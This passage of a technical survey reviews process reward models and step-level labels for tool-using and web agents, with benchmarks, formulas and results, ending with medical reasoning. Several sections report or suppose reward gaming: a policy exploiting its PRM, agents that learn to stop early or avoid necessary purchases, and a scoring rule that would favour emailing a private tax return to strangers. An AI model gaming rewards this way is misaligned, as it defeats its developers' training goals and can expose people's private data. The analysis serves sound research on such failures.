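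Step feedback gave higher success rates in all four comparisons, by 3.5 to 8.0 points. These results are more consistent than those for code, but the tests are small. On AndroidWorld, 3.5 points is four tasks. The success rates also don't account for the computation used in judging, which is considerable for StainFlow because a vision model examines every screen. With a 9-billion-parameter judge instead of a 27-billion-parameter one, StainFlow reached 60.3%.

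There is less evidence that the gains carry over to unfamiliar apps. StainFlow's training tasks came from the same templates as its test tasks, with different details filled in. Shang and colleagues trained and tested on the same three apps, and the TGPO paper doesn't describe a separate set of test tasks.

None of these agents learned from a checklist like Web-Shepherd's, and Zhang and colleagues also left training agents on WebArbiter's judgements to later work. The closest test is in the StainFlow paper, which compares StainFlow with ADMIRE, a method that rewards milestones drawn from earlier successful runs. With the same 27-billion-parameter judge, ADMIRE reached 57.8% on AndroidWorld, 3.5 points above the outcome reward, even though milestones can miss valid routes. StainFlow's gain was more than twice as large.

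## Human step labels for tool-using agents

The web-agent projects took most of their step labels from demonstrations, rules or judge models. For *AgentProcessBench*, Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026) had people label all 8,509 steps of 1,000 trajectories to test how well models judge an agent's work. The agents call tools, such as a search engine, a file command or an airline's booking system. A step is one message from the agent, which can be a tool call, a reply to the user or both.

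The team drew 50 tasks from each of four existing benchmarks and kept attempts at each task by five models, ranging from the small Qwen3-4B to GPT-5.

| Source | What the agent does | Steps per run (successful / failed) | Wrong steps in successful runs | Correct steps in failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Combines facts from several Wikipedia pages | 2.7 / 5.2 | 14.0% | 25.5% |
| GAIA | Does research with web and file tools | 4.0 / 7.8 | 12.4% | 27.1% |
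| BFCL | Carries out a series of requests by calling functions | 11.5 / 9.6 | 3.8% | 64.3% |
| τ²-Bench | Serves customers under a company's rules | 12.6 / 15.8 | 8.0% | 47.3% |

The last column shows that nearly two-thirds of the steps in failed BFCL runs were correct. Outcome supervision would label all of these steps as bad because it gives each run a single label.

### Correct, neutral and harmful steps

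Each step gets one of three labels.

| Label | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | Correct, and clearly moves the task forward | Calling the right tool, reading its output correctly, fixing an earlier mistake |
| 0 | Reasonable, but with little or no effect | Following a valid link that returns an error page, restating the plan |
| −1 | Incorrect or harmful | Inventing evidence, breaking a company rule, repeating a failed action unchanged |

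Like the positive label in PRM800K, +1 requires both validity and progress.

The neutral label exists because an agent often can't know what a tool will return until it tries. Suppose an agent searches for a report under its most likely title and finds nothing. The step is neutral because training on a −1 label would teach the agent not to look, while a +1 would teach it that any search is worth making. Repeating the failed search unchanged is usually labeled −1. Roughly one in twenty steps is neutral.

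### Labelling a mistake that the agent later corrects

One early mistake can make later steps useless even if the agent carries them out properly. Under the error-propagation rule Fan's team uses, every step that depends on a wrong step also gets −1 until the agent explicitly corrects the mistake or moves on to something unaffected by it.

Suppose a user asks for the population of the town where a company's founder was born:

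| Step | What the agent does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches for the company and finds the founder's name | +1 |
| 2 | Takes the birthplace from a page about someone else with the same name | −1 |
| 3 | Looks up the population of that town | −1 |
| 4 | Notices that the dates don't fit, says so and finds the right birthplace | +1 |
| 5 | Tries the right town's website, which is down | 0 |
| 6 | Finds the figure in census data and answers | +1 |

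Step 3 is a competent search that returns a true figure, but for the wrong town. The penalties stop at step 4. Uesato's rule for mathematics would have marked every step from step 2 onwards as incorrect, and ProcessBench would have recorded only that the first error was in step 2. Outcome supervision would have credited all six steps because the final answer is right.

The rule stops later steps from earning credit for work built on a mistake and gives annotators a consistent way to label them. But it also counts one mistake several times, and annotators still have to decide which steps depend on that mistake.

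### How closely the annotators agreed

The annotators had at least an undergraduate degree in computer science and a year's experience with language models, and had to pass a test first. Two of them labelled each trajectory independently, then resolved disagreements through discussion. Before the discussion, they agreed on 89.1% of steps. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance, was 0.767, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The correction matters because one label is much more common than the others. The agreement rate and kappa together imply that annotators choosing labels at random, in the same proportions, would have agreed on about 53% of steps.

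The annotators could also see official solutions, along with labels suggested by three models (DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). They probably didn't copy the suggestions wholesale, since their final labels matched each model's on only 66.9% to 72.1% of steps. Any smaller influence doesn't seem to have favoured the models that made the suggestions, since the most accurate judge in the main test was a Gemini model, which had supplied none.

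### How well models judge steps

Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as judges, measuring step accuracy and first-error accuracy. Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the judge's label matches the human one. First-error accuracy is the share of trajectories in which the judge and the annotators assign the first −1 to the same step, or neither assigns a −1.

In the birthplace example, a judge that labelled five of the six steps correctly but missed the mistake in step 2 would have a step accuracy of 83% and get no credit for finding the first error.

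Gemini 3 Flash Preview, in its thinking mode, did best on both measures. It labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but found the first error in only 65.8% of trajectories. The ranking of judges can differ between the two measures. Without thinking, the same model had higher step accuracy than GPT-5.2 Chat (78.3% against 74.8%) but lower first-error accuracy (55.0% against 61.1%). None of these judges is a current model, so the best scores today may well be higher.

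Step accuracy also makes judges look better than they are because most steps are correct. Given the proportions of labels in the paper, a judge that labeled every step +1 would score roughly 63%. Eight of the 11 open models scored lower.

Judges lean towards +1. The best closed model and the best open one both gave too many positive labels, and the open one did so more often. The same bias appears in judgements of whole runs. In *SWE-Critix* (2026), which covers more than 43,000 coding-agent trajectories, an untrained Qwen3 model recognised almost none of the failures. After training, it recognised 64% of failed runs and 85% of successful ones.

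A judge can miss an error or penalise correct steps, as one of the customer service runs shows. A passenger with a delayed flight said she was a Gold member, and the agent offered her compensation without checking her status. It later looked up her account, found that she was a regular member and told her so. The annotators gave −1 to the offer and +1 to every other step. Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave +1 to every step. GPT-5.2 caught the bad offer but misread a request for flight details as a promise of compensation, and wrongly penalised that step and two later ones.

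Neutral steps were the hardest to label, and judges most often mistook them for correct ones. Fan's team explains that the value of an exploratory step often becomes clear only later, for example when the agent uses what it found. But the prompt requires judges to assess each step using only the information available at the time. A judge that follows this rule strictly has to ignore some of the best evidence about whether a search was useful.

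Finding the first error seems even harder in long research tasks. In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) divided 2,790 research runs into spans, each covering several actions with one purpose, and had experts mark the harmful spans. They used two labels instead of three, so failed searches, tentative guesses and mistakes the agent recovered from all counted as non-errors. Even among successful runs, 36.9% contained an error. On a test set of 1,000 runs, four models found the first error in only 10.3% to 15.7% of runs when they simply read them. With a method that lists the agent's claims and checks the evidence for each, they found it in 19.9% to 24.1%.

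These figures aren't directly comparable with the 65.8% on AgentProcessBench, because every run in the research test contains an error, whereas a judge on AgentProcessBench also gets credit for recognising a flawless run. *ParaRecover* (2026), which covers agents that call several tools at once, adds the task of deciding how to recover after locating the error.

### Why giving up early can look accurate

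The share of correct steps is a poor way to compare the agents. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five agents but had a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on difficult tasks.

Suppose one agent takes two correct steps, makes a mistake and gives up. Its share of correct steps is 67%. A second agent takes the same three steps but continues for seven more, of which five depend on the mistake and two are correct. Its share is only 40%, though it did more useful work. The error-propagation rule widens this gap, since every further step that depends on the mistake adds a −1. First-error accuracy avoids the problem when comparing judges, because the number of steps after the first mistake doesn't affect it.

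The same problem could arise in training. An agent rewarded for its average step label could raise the average by stopping as soon as a task became difficult. This is the reverse of the padding that Dai's team found in code.

### Choosing among eight attempts

Fan's team tested whether step labels help in practice by using five of the judges to choose among eight attempts at each GAIA task. The table shows the percentage of tasks for which the chosen attempt was right. The outcome method takes the first attempt that the judge predicts will succeed. The step method takes the attempt with the highest share of +1 labels. The combined method filters by predicted outcome, then uses step labels to choose among the remaining attempts.

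| Judge | Outcome only | Steps only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 37.7 | 47.2 | 43.4 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 35.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 47.2 | 45.3 | 49.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking | 56.6 | 54.7 | 64.2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 56.6 | 54.7 | 58.5 |

Adding step labels to the outcome prediction improved the results of all five judges and raised the best from 56.6% to 64.2%. The percentages are consistent with a test of 53 tasks, so that gain would be four tasks and Gemini's would be one. Majority voting, which uses no judge, scored 49.1%, and only three of the five judges beat it even with step labels added. Perfect selection would have scored 77.4%.

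The outcome method was also easy to beat. It uses a yes-or-no prediction, so if a judge approves five attempts, the method picks the first. An ORM with graded scores, like SWE-RM, could rank the five without step labels. The experiment shows that step labels break ties better than the order of the attempts does, but it doesn't show that they add much to a good outcome score.

Choosing the attempt with the most +1 steps did worse with every judge than choosing the one with the largest share of +1 steps, probably because counting steps favours long attempts.

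### Comparing pairs of tool calls

Knowing which of two actions is better may be enough to choose an agent's next action. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from 984 pairs of actions, one correct and one plausible but wrong. Each test item also includes the history so far. The tasks come from the tool-use benchmarks BFCL, GTA, ToolTalk and ToolSandbox.

The pairs came from two methods. In the offline method, a model follows a known correct solution up to some step and then proposes its own next action. If the proposal's tool or main arguments really differ from the correct action's, according to a set of rules, it becomes the wrong action in the pair. This isolates a single mistake, but the action labelled wrong can be a valid alternative, as some of Web-Shepherd's rejected actions were. In the online method, the agent attempts the whole task. If it fails, a language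 model uses a reference solution to find the first wrong step and write a better one.

Three models then checked whether the supposedly correct action was better. The team kept pairs that all three approved, discarded those that all three rejected, and had people check some of the rest. In a sample of 100 pairs, people agreed with the models' verdicts 96% of the time.

One pair involves copying files into a backup folder. According to the tool's description, the copy command works only inside the current folder, so the agent has to change folders first. In the wrong action, the agent understands the request but breaks this rule by calling the command with the files' full paths, which would work on most computers.

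The table shows how often each judge picked the correct action, where guessing would give 50%. ToolPRM-GRPO is a PRM with 4 billion parameters that Li's team trained on other pairs from BFCL and ToolSandbox.

| Judge | GTA | ToolTalk | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolPRM-GRPO | 84.7 | 73.3 | 86.4 | 70.0 | 78.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 91.5 | 93.0 | 45.9 | 70.0 | 75.1 |
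| GPT-5 | 87.3 | 82.5 | 44.1 | 83.7 | 74.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.1 | 86.7 | 40.8 | 75.3 | 73.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 74.6 | 80.1 | 35.2 | 62.1 | 63.0 |
| Web-Shepherd 8B | 52.0 | 64.0 | 37.5 | 43.4 | 49.2 |

Large general models scored highest on AgentProcessBench, though its team tested no specially trained PRM. In Li and colleagues' tests, a small trained PRM comes first, and Web-Shepherd, which was trained on websites, does no better than guessing. They conclude that judging tool use takes specialised training.

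The BFCL column is a reason to doubt this. ToolPRM-GRPO leads only because of its BFCL score. On the other three sources it averages 76.0%, about eight points below each of the three large models. Those models did worse than chance on BFCL, which is hard to explain if the labels are sound, especially since GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 helped check the pairs. On AgentProcessBench, where people wrote the labels, the large closed models labelled 65% to 82% of BFCL steps correctly.

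The trained PRM may have learned something other than quality. In the online pairs, an annotating model wrote the correct action and the agent wrote the wrong one, so a PRM could learn to recognise the writer. But two other PRMs trained on the same sources scored only 47.7% and 57.7% on BFCL, so any such clue can't have been very obvious.

The benchmark seems to predict how useful a judge will be. When Li's team used various models to choose among eight candidates on GTA and BFCL, models with higher benchmark scores brought larger gains, and models that scored below 50% often made the results worse. This is more encouraging than the web-agent results, where accuracy on recorded steps was a poor guide to a judge's usefulness.

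### Training a judge without step labels

Both benchmarks are small for training data, and labelling more steps by hand would be slow. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, tried to train a step judge using only the final results of about 3,200 solutions or runs. Their method, TIPS, has the judge reason about an attempt, label each step and then predict whether the attempt succeeded, but only the prediction affects the reward. The idea is that a judge that checks steps carefully will predict the outcome more accurately, so training should strengthen careful checking.

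In mathematics, this raised a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on ProcessBench from 60.3 to 85.2. On AgentProcessBench, the same model's first-error accuracy rose only from 43.7% to 49.1%, and two other models gained 2.5 and 4.5 points. The team attributes the smaller gains to agent steps being less closely tied to the outcome. A mathematics solution with no wrong steps normally has the right answer, but an agent can fail without taking any clearly wrong step, because it never made a necessary search or gathered too little evidence. A judge can therefore learn to predict failure without learning which step to label −1.

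### Separating valid calls from useful ones

An earlier project had already used step labels to train tool-using agents. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *StepTool*, scored two properties of each tool call separately:

*reward for a step = α × whether the call succeeded + contribution to the final answer*

The constant α balances the two. Rules checked the tool's name and arguments, and GPT-4 used the response to check whether the call had really worked. GPT-4 also rated the contribution from 0 to 5. The last step's reward depended only on whether the agent had solved the task.

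In one example, a user wanted a website for streaming or downloading a film. An agent trained only to imitate good runs called a tool that fetches comments on videos. The call was valid and returned comments on the right film, but these didn't help find a website. After training with StepTool, the agent called the download tool. AgentProcessBench's single label can't separate whether a call succeeded from whether it helped, because a failed but reasonable call and a successful but redundant one can both get 0.

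Across four test sets, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with StepTool completed 5.7 to 10.2 percentage points more tasks than with PPO and a reward for the final answer alone. On the largest set, the success rate was 61.1%, compared with 50.9%. StepTool also changed how the training algorithm handled a sequence of steps, so the step rewards weren't the only difference, but removing those rewards clearly lowered the results. GPT-4 also judged whether the agents had completed the test tasks, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce responses that GPT-4 tends to score well.

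## Scoring agent steps by their effect on the chance of success

StepTool had GPT-4 rate how much each tool call contributed to the final answer. Progress, the change in the agent's chance of completing the task, measures that contribution more exactly.

Suppose a user asks an agent to find last year's tax return on a shared drive and email it to the accountant, Dana. The agent completes tasks like this 30% of the time, so its chance at the start is 0.30. It searches the drive for "tax return", and from there it succeeds 45% of the time. The search has a promise of 0.45 and makes progress of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15. The whole run might look like this:

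| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches the drive | 0.30 | 0.45 | +0.15 |
| Opens the return for the wrong year | 0.45 | 0.40 | −0.05 |
| Finds the right file | 0.40 | 0.75 | +0.35 |
| Emails it to the likeliest of three contacts called Dana, who is the accountant | 0.75 | 1.00 | +0.25 |

Nobody had to decide whether opening the wrong file was a mistake. The scores add up to 0.70, the final result minus the starting chance of success, so if the estimates are accurate, an agent can't increase its total by adding steps. As in mathematics, the estimates depend on the policy, so a better agent might start at 0.60 and gain little from the search.

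### Actions that cannot be undone

Rollout labelling would estimate the 0.45 by letting the agent continue several times from the search results, but each continuation might send a real email. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites sent emails and deleted files as reasons why repeated continuations aren't feasible for agents at scale. A developer can run the continuations on a copy of the mailbox and drive, but can't return live websites or real customers to their earlier state.

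*Choosing Before Acting* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that continuations also have to make further tool calls, which makes the estimates slow and noisy. In its pilot study, 95% of failed runs were unrecoverable after going back one step, and 76% were still unrecoverable after going back four. Nearly all continuations from late in a failed run therefore fail, and more informative ones have to start earlier and run longer.

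Most of the experiments below avoid the problem by using simulations that a program can reset. The two most common are ALFWorld, a text game with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it in a cabinet, and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

### Averaging over repeated runs

Two separate projects from 2025 are called AgentPRM. The first, *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025), estimates promise without restarting the agent partway through a task. The agent attempts each task many times from the beginning, and a program groups the runs with the same history and next action.

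*step label = average final reward of all the runs that contain the step*

If 20 runs begin with the same search and 9 succeed, the search scores 0.45. The full formula also discounts rewards that come later. A step that occurs in only one run takes that run's result as its score, so the method suits a text game with short commands better than an open-ended task where no two runs are alike.

In each round, Choudhury trains a PRM on the labels, then uses reinforcement learning to make the policy favour actions that the PRM scores highly, while keeping it close to its previous version. The new policy then generates the runs used to train the next PRM, because the old estimates no longer describe it well.

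After learning to imitate successful runs, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 64.9% on unseen ALFWorld tasks. Three rounds of further training raised this to 73.9%, 85.8% and 88.1%. Letting a PRM choose among 16 proposed actions at every turn brought the final score to 91.0%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model with no training on the game, scored 76.1%. The gains are large, but they can't be attributed to the step scores without a comparison to a policy trained by reinforcement learning on final results alone.

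The policy also learned to exploit the PRM. In one experiment with a PRM trained on 10,000 runs, success peaked at 82% and then fell to 70% while the PRM's scores kept rising. Choudhury tried to detect this by training several PRMs on different parts of the data, but all their scores rose together.

A variant called InversePRM learns to distinguish an expert's steps from the agent's own and uses that distinction as the reward, so it doesn't need final results. With 10,000 expert demonstrations, it reached 86.6% after two rounds, compared with 63.4% for imitating the demonstrations alone.

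### Learning from changes in the prediction

For the other AgentPRM, Xi and colleagues used temporal-difference learning, in which a model learns partly from changes in its own predictions. The PRM reads a recorded run and predicts the chance of success after each step. Each step then has an error:

*error = prediction after the step − prediction before it*

At the last step, the actual result, 1 or 0, takes the place of the prediction. The PRM's new target for a step combines that step's error with the later ones, which count for less the further away they are:

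*target = prediction before the step + its error + λ × the next error + λ² × the one after that, and so on*

Suppose the tax-return task has only two steps, searching and emailing, and the PRM predicts 0.30 before the search and 0.45 after it. The search has an error of +0.15. If the run succeeds, the email has an error of 1 − 0.45 = +0.55. With λ at 0.95, the value Xi's team used, the target for the search is 0.30 + 0.15 + 0.95 × 0.55, or about 0.97. If the run fails, the target is about 0.02. When 45% of runs succeed, the targets average 0.45, which matches the actual success rate.

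If λ were 0, the target would be 0.45 whatever the result of the run. A low λ makes the targets steadier but more dependent on predictions that may be wrong.

Xi and colleagues train the PRM to match both these targets and the differences between neighbouring ones, so that it learns promise and progress. Results were worse when it was trained on the targets alone. Choudhury, by contrast, found little difference between predicting promise and ranking actions taken from the same position, though the ranking version had less data to learn from.

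The table shows results for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The search keeps the eight best partial runs and tries eight next actions from each. In BabyAI, the agent finds and moves objects in a grid world, and in TextCraft, it crafts items using Minecraft recipes. The BabyAI figures are average rewards and the others are success rates.

| Reward model | WebShop | BabyAI | TextCraft |
|---|---|---|---|
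| ORM | 57.0 | 83.7 | 43.3 |
| PRM that gives every step the run's result | 54.5 | 89.1 | 44.3 |
| AgentPRM | 76.0 | 89.8 | 56.7 |

Each test has 90 to 100 tasks, so the WebShop lead is 19 tasks. With a model of half a billion parameters, AgentPRM led by about five points at most.

AgentPRM also beat rollout labelling with 16 continuations per step, which scored 70.5% on WebShop and used 1.9 times as many tokens. The rollout baseline used hard labels, which lucky continuations can make wrong, so soft labels might have narrowed the gap.

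Training the PRM this way requires no continuations, but the search in the table still has to maintain eight copies of the environment. An agent working in a real mailbox couldn't do that, so it would have to use the PRM more as Choudhury did, to rank proposed actions before carrying one out.

### Comparing tool calls before making them

Li and colleagues designed their method, CITA, for that kind of choice. Recorded runs show what happened after the agent's tool call, but not what would have happened after a different one. The agent's own preference is a poor guide, since at 49% of the points where runs diverged, the tool it ranked higher had a lower success rate than an alternative.

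CITA trains a model to estimate the chance of success after each possible tool call, using pairs of alternatives. Some pairs come from recorded runs that took different actions in similar situations. For others, a language model generates a continuation of the task after each call. The rest come from a simulator that never calls a real tool. It assigns each tool a success rate and each move between tools a reliability, drawing both at random around figures from the logs. It then multiplies these values along a path. For example, two tools with success rates of 0.9, joined by a move with a reliability of 0.8, would give 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 0.65.

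Across three tool-use benchmarks and two models, agents trained and guided by CITA completed 49.7% of tasks on average, about ten points more than the best earlier method in each setting. Removing the simulated pairs lowered performance by 11 points, more than any other change the team tested. This is surprising because the simulator models only how often tools succeed and follow one another, not what the user wants. GPT-4o judged whether tasks were complete by reading the runs, so the absolute figures are less certain than if a program had checked the results.

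Xi's AgentPRM averaged 22.6% in the same tests, below the 28.3% for an agent simply prompted to reason before acting. Li's team ran both baselines itself, and these tasks are very different from the games on which AgentPRM did well.

### Reading progress from a model's probabilities

In June 2026, Oh and colleagues proposed Progress Advantage, a step score that requires no reward model. It compares how likely a model is to take an action after reinforcement learning with how likely it was before, on the assumption that training made helpful actions more likely.

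The derivation starts from the usual goal of such training, which is to earn a high reward without moving far from a reference model, normally the model before training. At any point in a task, let Q(a) be the expected future reward after action a, allowing for later penalties. Training then looks for the probabilities p(a) that maximise

*average of [Q(a) − β × log (p(a) ÷ reference probability of a)]*

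where β sets the size of the penalty for moving away from the reference. The solution is

*p(a) = reference probability of a × exp((Q(a) − V) ÷ β)*

Here V is the value of the current position, and it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the step score:

*Q(a) − V = β × log (p(a) ÷ reference probability of a)*

The left side measures how much better the action is than the position it starts from, which is a form of progress. A developer can compute the right side from the two models, except for β, which is the same for every action and so doesn't affect their ranking. If training raised the probability of a search from 0.02 to 0.10, the log ratio is log 5, or about 1.6. A polite phrase that stayed at 0.60 scores 0, although it is much more probable than the search. In practice, the log ratio is calculated for each token, and a further rule combines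 the results into a score for each step.

This result assumes that training reached the best possible policy, that the reference is the model training started from, and that training penalised moving away from that model. Many current algorithms limit the size of each update instead of applying a penalty. Oh and colleagues prove that a tight enough limit keeps the two models close, but this is weaker than proving that the formula holds. Developers also rarely release the exact reference model, so the team mostly used the public base model instead.

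The choice of reference can matter a lot. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, scoring with the true reference selected a successful attempt out of 128 for each of 64 puzzles, while scoring with the base model as the reference did only 4.1 points better than choosing at random.

Even so, the score was useful for choosing among eight runs. The table shows the average success rate over four benchmarks.

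| Method | Gemma 4 4B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight runs | 33.1 | 54.7 |
| One run that always takes the likeliest token | 33.4 | 54.6 |
| Best rival scoring method | 33.6 | 55.8 |
| Progress Advantage | 38.8 | 62.1 |
| Perfect choice | 45.4 | 67.5 |

Progress Advantage improved on the single run in the second row only on WebShop and τ²-Bench's airline tasks. It did not improve on BFCL, and it did slightly worse on AgentDojo, a set of general tool-use tasks. For each task, the team chose the rule for combining token scores, though they report that one fixed rule also beat the rival methods.

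The score can also help monitor an agent. On the airline tasks, it ranked a successful run above a failed one 72% to 87% of the time, depending on the model, where guessing would give 50%. It did better than Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a judge for three of the four models, but on τ²-Bench's retail tasks Claude did better for three of the four.

These scores measure what the developer's training rewarded, which may differ from success at the current task. For example, a model trained mainly to give well-formatted answers would have learned little about working out which Dana is the accountant.

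### Credit from a decision model or from attention

Two methods from November 2026 give agents credit for individual steps during training, without step labels or extra runs. For DM-PRM, Fan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models Are General-Purpose Process Reward Models*, used Jev 1.13, a commercial model that answers yes-or-no questions with probabilities. After each run, they asked whether each step had made progress. The answer is a judgement about progress, not a measurement of how the chance of success changed. Training adds it to the ordinary advantage after standardising it:

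*step credit = (probability of "yes" − average for comparable steps) ÷ spread of the scores*

The team didn't train Jev, but they wrote a question for each environment that explained what counts as progress. In ALFWorld, visiting a new place that might hold a needed object counts, while returning to a searched place without a reason doesn't. Jev's input also included whether the run had succeeded, but the outcome explained only 7% of the variation in its scores, compared with 39% for the kind of step.

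*ATTNSR* (2026) uses the policy's attention, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier part of the text. Starting at the final step, it traces these weights backwards to find which earlier steps the agent relied on, directly or through other steps. It then divides a small reward among them:

*step reward = 0.25 × confidence × (run's result − recent average result) × step's share of the attention*

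If a run succeeds when the recent average is 0.6 and confidence in the attention pattern is 0.5, the steps share a reward of 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.05. A step with 30% of the attention gets 0.015. All steps get rewards of the same sign, so a useless detour that the agent later refers to gains credit if the run succeeds, and a good search loses credit if the run fails. The paper treats attention as a sign of relevance, not proof that a step caused the result.

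DM-PRM can give credit for good steps in failed runs, which matters most early in training. In the first round, all eight attempts failed on 9 of the 16 ALFWorld tasks and 14 of the 16 WebShop tasks. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed with and without each method.

| Method | ALFWorld, without | ALFWorld, with | WebShop, without | WebShop, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DM-PRM, added to GRPO (1.5B model) | 66.3 | 90.0 | 59.1 | 72.2 |
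| AttnSR, added to PPO (7B model) | 91.2 | 97.1 | 40.2 | 41.0 |

The models and training set-ups differ, so the table can't show which method is better. DM-PRM's gains were smaller, about 5 points on ALFWorld and 2 to 3.5 on WebShop, when the team added it to training methods that already gave credit to steps. Scoring cost less than $20 per ALFWorld run, and training finished sooner because the agents took fewer steps.

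AttnSR's gain on ALFWorld was statistically significant, but the WebShop difference could easily be due to chance. On ALFWorld, a control that simply gave later steps more reward scored only 92.3%. In the same paper, Xi's AgentPRM scored 92.0% on ALFWorld, two tasks more than PPO alone, and a method that used a language model to judge each turn scored 96.7%, one task fewer than AttnSR.

### Harmful shortcuts and useful checks

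A step that improves the chance of success may still be bad. In the tax-return task, emailing the Dana most likely to be the accountant has a promise of 0.75. Emailing all three Danas has a promise of 1.00 if the test checks only whether the accountant received the file, so a PRM that scores promise would give that step a higher score even though it sends someone's tax return to two strangers. Checking whether the file contains anyone else's private details would leave the chance of success at 0.75 and get no credit.

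The definition of success is at fault here. If the test fails any run that sends the file to the wrong person, emailing all three has a promise of 0. Looking up the accountant's address on an old invoice would earn credit under either test, if the agent uses what it finds. Oh and colleagues give an example in which the outcome does depend on following rules. An airline agent looked up a booking and correctly refused to cancel it, and Progress Advantage gave positive scores to the lookups and most of the explanation.

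A better test still doesn't solve the problem of rare harm. If a check prevents failure in one run out of 200, its progress is 0.005. An estimate based on 20 runs with a success rate of 0.45 has a standard error of about 0.11, so the check's effect would be too small to detect. People can instead label such a step directly, as AgentProcessBench's annotators did when an airline agent offered compensation without checking the passenger's status.

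Training with DM-PRM quickly reduced looking around, examining objects and checking the inventory from 23% of the agent's steps to 3%. In ALFWorld this is an improvement, because these actions seldom help. Fan and colleagues also tried a simple rule that gave credit to any valid step that had an effect and wasn't a repeat. The agent responded by looking around more, and its success rate after 60 rounds was 11.7%, compared with 32.0% for GRPO alone. But if an agent has access to real accounts, scoring its steps with a question that counts looking around as idle could teach it to stop checking before it acts.

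The opposite happened on WebShop, where necessary steps got low scores. The untrained agent usually bought the wrong product, so buying scored 0.08 on average and searching 0.46. When the team compared every step with the same average, the agent learned to avoid buying, and the number of purchases in 128 attempts fell from 39 to 23 within three rounds. The team fixed this by comparing purchases only with other purchases, and searches only with other searches.

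*RSPO* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) limits the influence of step scores more strictly. It trains a temporary copy of the agent on step rewards and lets it explore. The real agent then learns from its own runs and a small share of the copy's runs, about one in eight, using only the final results as rewards. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this beat ordinary GRPO by 5.7 points on ALFWorld and 5.5 on WebShop. The method reduces the damage that inaccurate step scores can do, but an agent trained this way would still learn to email all three Danas if the final test allowed it.

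## Checking clinical reasoning against guidelines and evidence

A false reasoning step can leave the chance of a correct final answer unchanged, which is a serious problem in medicine. *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from its test for reward models. Step 5 of the reasoning cites an AFP result (from a blood test that helps identify some tumours) that is not in the patient's record. Steps 8 and 9 rely on that result, but the final diagnosis, immature teratoma, is still correct.

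Outcome supervision would credit the whole solution. Rollout labelling would probably mark step 5 correct too, because most continuations would still reach teratoma from the patient's real findings. But a doctor reading the solution would think the patient had taken a test that was never done.

### Labelling steps with documents at hand

Rollout labelling can also reject sound medical reasoning. *Med-PRM* (Yun, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) describes an exam question about a woman with double vision, weight loss, a fast pulse, an enlarged thyroid and bulging eyes. Her eye problems come from a build-up of material in the eye sockets, a feature of Graves' disease, but a model attributed them to overactive nerves. The table shows four of the model's six reasoning steps, with 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect.

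| Step | Reasoning | Rollout label | Judge's label | Experts' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The symptoms suggest a condition affecting the whole body | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | The eye signs suggest thyroid disease | 0.125 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Overactive nerves are the likely cause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | The nerves pull back the eyelids, so the eyes can't converge | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first two steps are sound, but they got low rollout labels because the model that continued from them rarely found the right answer. The judge model had a reference text that showed where the real mistake was. It explained that an overactive thyroid of any cause can pull back the eyelids, but only Graves' disease adds double vision.

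To find such texts, Yun's team uses the question and a solution as a query to search clinical guidelines, textbooks, a rare-disease collection and StatPearls, a reference work for clinicians. The search takes 100 documents from each of these four sources and keeps the best 32 of the 400. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, reads the documents, the question, the correct answer and the solution, then labels each step. Labelling the training data from about 11,700 questions cost roughly $20.

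The team then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the labels. This PRM, called Med-PRM, receives the question, the solution and up to 3,072 tokens of documents, but not the correct answer. A solution's score is its lowest step score.

The labels depend on the correct answer as well as the documents, because the judge must give a 0 to any explanation that doesn't match that answer. The judge's instructions also describe the solutions as wrong, so they suit the Graves' example better than the teratoma example, where the answer is right but a step is false.

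One physician and two senior medical students labelled 180 steps to check the method. On hard questions, the judge's labels correlated with theirs at 0.71, compared with 0.34 for soft rollout labels and 0.31 for hard rollout labels. On easier questions, the correlations were much closer, at 0.74, 0.64 and 0.70 respectively. This fits the Graves' example, since continuations fail most often on hard questions. However, the sample had only three questions of each kind.

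### Choosing among 64 answers

Yun and colleagues tested Med-PRM on five multiple-choice benchmarks and two with open-ended diagnoses. The table shows average accuracy when each PRM chose among the same 64 solutions from Llama 3.1 8B. MedS³ is an earlier medical PRM that also learned from rollouts.

| PRM | Best-of-64 | Weighted majority voting |
|---|---|---|
| Soft rollout labels | 69.0 | 71.0 |
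| Hard rollout labels | 67.5 | 70.6 |
| MedS³ | 68.8 | 70.9 |
| Med-PRM | 72.4 | 72.7 |

A single solution scored 64.8%, and plain majority voting scored 70.0%. Med-PRM added 2.7 points to majority voting. The PRMs with rollout labels added at most one point, and they did worse than majority voting when they picked a single solution.

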